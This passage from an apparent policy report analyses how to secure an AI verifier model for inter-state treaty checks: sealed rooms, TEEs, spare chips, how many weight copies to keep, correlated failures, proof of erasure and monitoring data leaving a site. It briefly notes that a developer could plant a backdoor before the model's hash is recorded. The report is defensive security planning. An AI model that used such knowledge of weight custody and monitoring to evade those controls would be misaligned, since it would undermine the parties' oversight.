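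Baker and colleagues had in mind thousands of chips running for months. A verifier needs far fewer chips and would run for only a few days a year, so the parties could check everything that enters or leaves the room. They could probably build a trial version with existing equipment, but they should let outside experts attack it for a long time before relying on it. Cankaya notes that a cheat could also practise in secret on a replica of the room.

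### Theft, modification and denial

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on its own protects well against an administrator who works through software or a thief who breaks in over the network, but poorly against a custodian with an engineering laboratory, and perhaps not at all against the chip's maker. A jointly guarded room is stronger against both the custodian and the maker. Neither the TEE nor the room helps if state A's developer kept a copy of the weights from training.

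A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a statement that the agreed weights, prompt and input produced the verdict. This shows that none of them was modified, provided that nobody has stolen or misused the signing key. The parties can also confirm the result on their own machines inside a shared room. But the signed statement would still be valid if the developer had built a backdoor into the model before the parties recorded its hash.

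Sealed hardware does little to prevent denial of access, because A can still cut the power, or set off a memory wipe and call it an accident. The parties would then have to repeat the attestation and release the key again, so they should schedule each check early enough to allow for this. Batteries would help with short sessions. Thirteen chips drawing a total of 9 kilowatts would use 54 kilowatt-hours in six hours, about as much as an electric car's battery holds, and cooling would add to that.

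Repairs give A another way to delay. If each of the 13 chips has a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fail. A could refuse to replace a failed chip, refuse to admit B's inspectors, or claim export rules prevent delivery of a new one. Sealing three tested spares into the room at the start would cut the chance of having fewer than 13 working chips within a year to about 0.7%, assuming the spares fail at the same rate and all failures are independent.

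Eventually the spares would run out. Inspectors from both sides should test any new part before it goes in, since a repair is a good opportunity to install a doctored chip. They should then destroy the old part together. The deadline suggested earlier for unanswered queries could apply to repairs too.

Software updates need a similar rule. Every fix changes the program's hash, so both states have to approve it. If one state refuses to approve a fix for a known security hole, the other has to choose between using a vulnerable machine and losing the verifier. The states could agree in advance that a neutral laboratory may approve urgent fixes to the surrounding software, while any change to the weights or the prompt still needs both states' consent.

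## How many copies to keep and where

A sealed room can keep the verifier's weights secret, but a fire, a raid or a war could still leave everyone without them. Each copy kept elsewhere makes it less likely that the parties lose the verifier altogether, but adds a place from which the weights could be stolen.

### The basic trade-off

Suppose n sites each hold a copy of the weights that a thief could run straight away. In any year, each site has probability p of theft and probability q of going out of action for the rest of the year, and what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. The weights stay secret only if every site avoids theft, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The parties lose the verifier only if every site is out of action, which has probability q^n.

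The table uses p = 2% and q = 10%. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured either one for a verifier.

| Usable copies | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |

The second copy cuts the risk of total loss by 9 percentage points and adds about 2 points of theft risk, which is usually worthwhile. The third adds almost as much theft risk but cuts the risk of loss by only 0.9 points, and the fourth cuts it by only 0.09.

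The parties can also recover from a loss more easily than from a theft, because they can rebuild a site or train another verifier but can't take back a stolen copy.

### Encrypted copies and running copies

A thief who steals an encrypted copy also needs the key, and has about a 0.7% chance per year of getting enough key shares under the 2-of-3 rule described earlier. If the parties keep five encrypted copies at sites with the same 2% risk of theft, the chance that someone gets both a copy and the key within a year is about 0.07%, compared with 9.6% for five copies that can be used without a key.

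The danger grows over time, because a thief can keep the file and wait for the key. Over ten years, there is a 64% chance that someone steals at least one of the five files. If the holders refresh their shares every year, the key has about a 7% chance of leaking in that period, so the chance of both is about 4.5%. With only one encrypted copy, it would be 1.3%, so the extra copies add a small risk.

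To restart the verifier, the parties need enough key holders and 13 suitable chips as well as a surviving copy of the weights. Suppose there is a 0.7% chance that the holders have lost too many shares and a 10% chance that the only standby machines are unusable. The parties would then fail to restart the verifier 10.6% of the time, even with five encrypted copies. A sixth copy would make no noticeable difference, but a second set of machines at another site would cut the failure rate to 1.7%.

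Restarting from an encrypted copy is slow because key holders might need two or three days to travel, as ICANN's do in an emergency, and the parties would want to repeat their test questions before trusting the restored model. A running copy at another site can take over within minutes. But a verifier that gives eight verdicts a year can usually be offline for a week, so it needs few running copies. It would need more if the treaty relied on quick answers during a crisis.

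### When several sites fail together

The formula q^n works only if the sites fail independently, which is unlikely in a war. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the region can keep running if one zone fails. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, and knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Bahrain region initially lost one zone, then went completely offline when a second failed in April.

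On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS had begun advising customers to leave Bahrain after the damage in March, and most left before the second zone failed (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). The UAE is now considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI data centre. A verifier would be easier to protect this way because it needs only a small room.

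Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. A verifier's sites could also be attacked because of what they host. A state that expected a bad verdict would want to disable all of them, so the parties can't assume that attacks on different sites would be independent.

Suppose each site still has a 10% chance of failing in a year, but 2 of those 10 percentage points come from the risk of a regional war that would disable every site in the region.

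| Copies in the region | Chance of total loss if sites fail independently | Chance of total loss with the shared war risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding more copies in that region cannot bring the risk below 2%. But moving one of three copies to a distant region with its own 10% risk reduces the chance of losing all three from 2.1% to about 0.3%.

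Sites can also share weaknesses that a map doesn't show. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly but eventually failed, because staff couldn't get through the chaos in the streets to tend it. The paper's model suggests that extra copies help little unless they are also more independent. The paper also stresses finding silent faults early, because a drive can lose data without anyone noticing until they need it. Each custodian should therefore hash its encrypted copy every few months, so that any damage is found while other good copies still exist to replace it.

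Nath, Yu and colleagues used records of real outages on three networks to test ways of storing data (*Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, 2006), including keeping four whole copies of a file and cutting it into 16 fragments, any eight of which could rebuild it. If machines failed independently, the fragmented file would be unavailable about 30 times less often than the whole copies. With realistic joint failures, it was unavailable about 100 times more often, probably because one large outage could hit nine fragments, too many to rebuild the file, and still leave one of the four copies working. The records are more than 20 years old and show whether machines responded, not whether anyone destroyed them, but they are still a good reason to store encrypted weights as whole files.

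### What digital archives do differently

Librarians have long experience of keeping copies independent. LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a system developed at Stanford University that libraries use to preserve electronic journals. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* reports that it keeps from 6 to 80 or more copies of each item. Each library owns and runs its own copy, so no single password or budget cut can affect them all. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* explains how the libraries' computers find damage by voting on what a document should contain, and then repair the copies that are wrong.

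A verifier's custodians could adopt LOCKSS's separate owners, administrators and budgets, but they would have to limit the number of copies more strictly. According to *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, LOCKSS tries to make each copy cheap rather than keep the number of copies low. That is sensible for journals, which the libraries' readers may see anyway. LOCKSS also avoids long-term secrets such as encryption keys, while a verifier's backups depend on one.

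*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how an institution run by advanced AI could preserve its systems for millions of years. The chance that random damage changes most copies of the same data falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data that a computer can use to repair mistakes, give the same protection with much less storage.

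The parties to a verifier need only one intact copy of the weights, because they can check each copy against a signed hash. If each of five copies has a 10% chance of damage, there is a 0.9% chance that at least three are damaged, which could defeat a majority vote among the copies. With the hash, the parties lose the model only if all five are damaged, and the chance of that is 0.001%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it is fair to assume failures are independent for small hardware errors, but not for larger events, such as a meteor that hits the whole computer. They recommend storing the data in many distant places and replacing copies one at a time as they fail, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. They mainly have in mind an institution with no serious rivals. For a verifier, deliberate attack is the main problem, because its sites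 would face two powerful states that might each want it gone at some point.

Shared weaknesses affect theft differently from loss. If one flaw would expose every running site, adding sites barely raises the chance of a theft. Varying the chips and software makes sense for key shares, because a thief needs several of them. But a thief needs only one running copy, so each additional design gives the thief another chance to find a weak site. The parties should therefore probably use their best-tested design at every running site and vary the locations, owners and power supplies instead.

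### A cable cut, a seizure and a war

Suppose the parties have two running sites, in neutral States M and N on different continents. They also keep five spare encrypted copies, one each in States A and B and three in other neutral states far apart. One of those states, P, also has a tested set of idle machines. Each encrypted file has its own key, which the parties split among several holders. The running sites load the model only for checks, and their machines wipe their memory if they lose contact with the outside.

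If an anchor cuts site N's cable during a check, N's machines wipe themselves and site M finishes the check. The parties lose only the comparison between the two sites' verdicts. N can repeat the check once the cable works and the holders have released N's key again.

In a seizure, N's police take the machines despite N's legal promise not to enter. If the wipe works, N has only an encrypted file, and the parties destroy that file's key. M keeps the verifier running while the holders open the copy in P to replace N's. If the wipe fails, N has the readable weights, and no backup can undo that. The parties would then have to train a new verifier, though M could run the old one in the meantime if they still trusted it.

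Suppose that in a war, missiles destroy M's site and cut off two of the encrypted copies, while N keeps working. Like the AWS customers who moved early, the parties should prepare P after the first strike instead of waiting for N to fail too. But they should load the weights there only when they need them, since thieves may reach a site more easily in wartime.

If A and B are fighting each other, they will probably stop using the verifier, and the custodians' priority should change from keeping it available to keeping it secret. M and N should wipe their machines, and the neutral key holders should refuse to help either side open the copies in A and B. The three copies in neutral states would still be there if the treaty resumed.

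### Proving that a copy is gone

A custodian that deletes its copy of the weights when a site closes can't prove that it kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary data is undetectable, as *Proving Erasure* (2019) notes. The parties therefore can't be sure that closing a site leaves one copy fewer.

Research on proof of erasure mostly deals with the narrower question of whether one device has overwritten its memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to fill the memory with meaningless data so that no room remains for anything else. For example, an inspector could send a one-terabyte drive a terabyte of random numbers and then ask for randomly chosen blocks back. To keep even a heavily compressed 144-gigabyte copy of the weights, the drive would have to discard about 14% of the random data. If the inspector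 asked for thirty blocks, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was missing.

A cheat could keep the random data on another machine and pass the questions to it. Earlier methods prevented this by isolating the device, for instance inside a cage that blocks radio signals. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) instead proves that three methods that time the replies work if the other machine is too far away to answer in time. In one of them, the inspector sends only a short random number, from which the device must calculate the data that fills its memory. The device could still keep a small part of its old contents.

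Bursuc and colleagues designed these methods for small, cheap devices, and the timing checks would be harder to use on a large drive. A solid-state drive takes roughly 100 microseconds to reply, long enough for a signal to travel 10 kilometres along an optical fibre and back, so a helper computer with faster memory in the next building could answer in time. The inspector would also have to be sure that the drive had no hidden capacity. When a site closes, it is probably simpler for both sides to watch the drives being shredded.

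None of this rules out a copy somewhere else. *Proving Erasure* suggests that the owner store the data as quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. The server holding them can later produce a token that certifies it has erased them. But no one can yet store a terabyte in this form for years. A machine running the model would also have to turn the weights into ordinary numbers, and could copy them then.

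A more practical approach is to record what leaves each site from the day the weights arrive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable into and out of a data centre and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the original data, which a privacy-preserving facility would check. A separate device would remove messages hidden in the traffic's timing or technical headers. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

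For a verifier, such a record would make it risky to send the weights out over the network. It would not reveal a copy made before the taps were installed or one carried out on a drive. The parties should therefore count every site that has ever held readable weights, including closed ones. If they have three running sites and replace one every two years, eight sites will have held readable weights after ten years. Encrypted copies can move more freely, but running copies should stay where they are unless their site becomes unsafe.

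### Choosing the number

To choose n, the parties can compare the harm from a theft, T, with the harm from losing every usable copy, L. Their expected harm in a year is T × [1 − (1 − p)^n] + L × q^n. Adding one copy to the existing n raises the chance of theft by p(1 − p)^n and lowers the chance of total loss by q^n(1 − q). The extra copy is worth having if L × q^n(1 − q) is greater than T × p(1 − p)^n.

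With the illustrative values p = 2% and q = 10%, this gives:

| Cost of loss divided by cost of theft (L ÷ T) | Best number of usable copies |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.22 to 2.1 | 2 |
| 2.1 to 21 | 3 |
| 21 to 205 | 4 |

Each further copy is worthwhile only if loss is about ten times as bad, relative to theft, as it had to be to justify the previous copy, so even rough estimates of L and T should put the parties within one copy of the best number. If the sites share a risk such as a regional war, the parties should replace q^n with a figure that accounts for that risk.

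If the parties think a theft would be three times as bad as losing the verifier, then T = 3 and L = 1. L ÷ T is 0.33, for which the recommended number of copies in the table is two. The expected harm is 0.160 with one copy, 0.129 with two and 0.177 with three.

That calculation leaves out the encrypted backups. If they could reliably restore the service within a week, losing every running copy might do only a tenth as much harm. L would fall to 0.1 and L ÷ T to 0.03, and one running copy would be enough. The parties might still want a second running copy to repeat each check and catch a falsified verdict, though it would add about two percentage points to the annual risk of theft.
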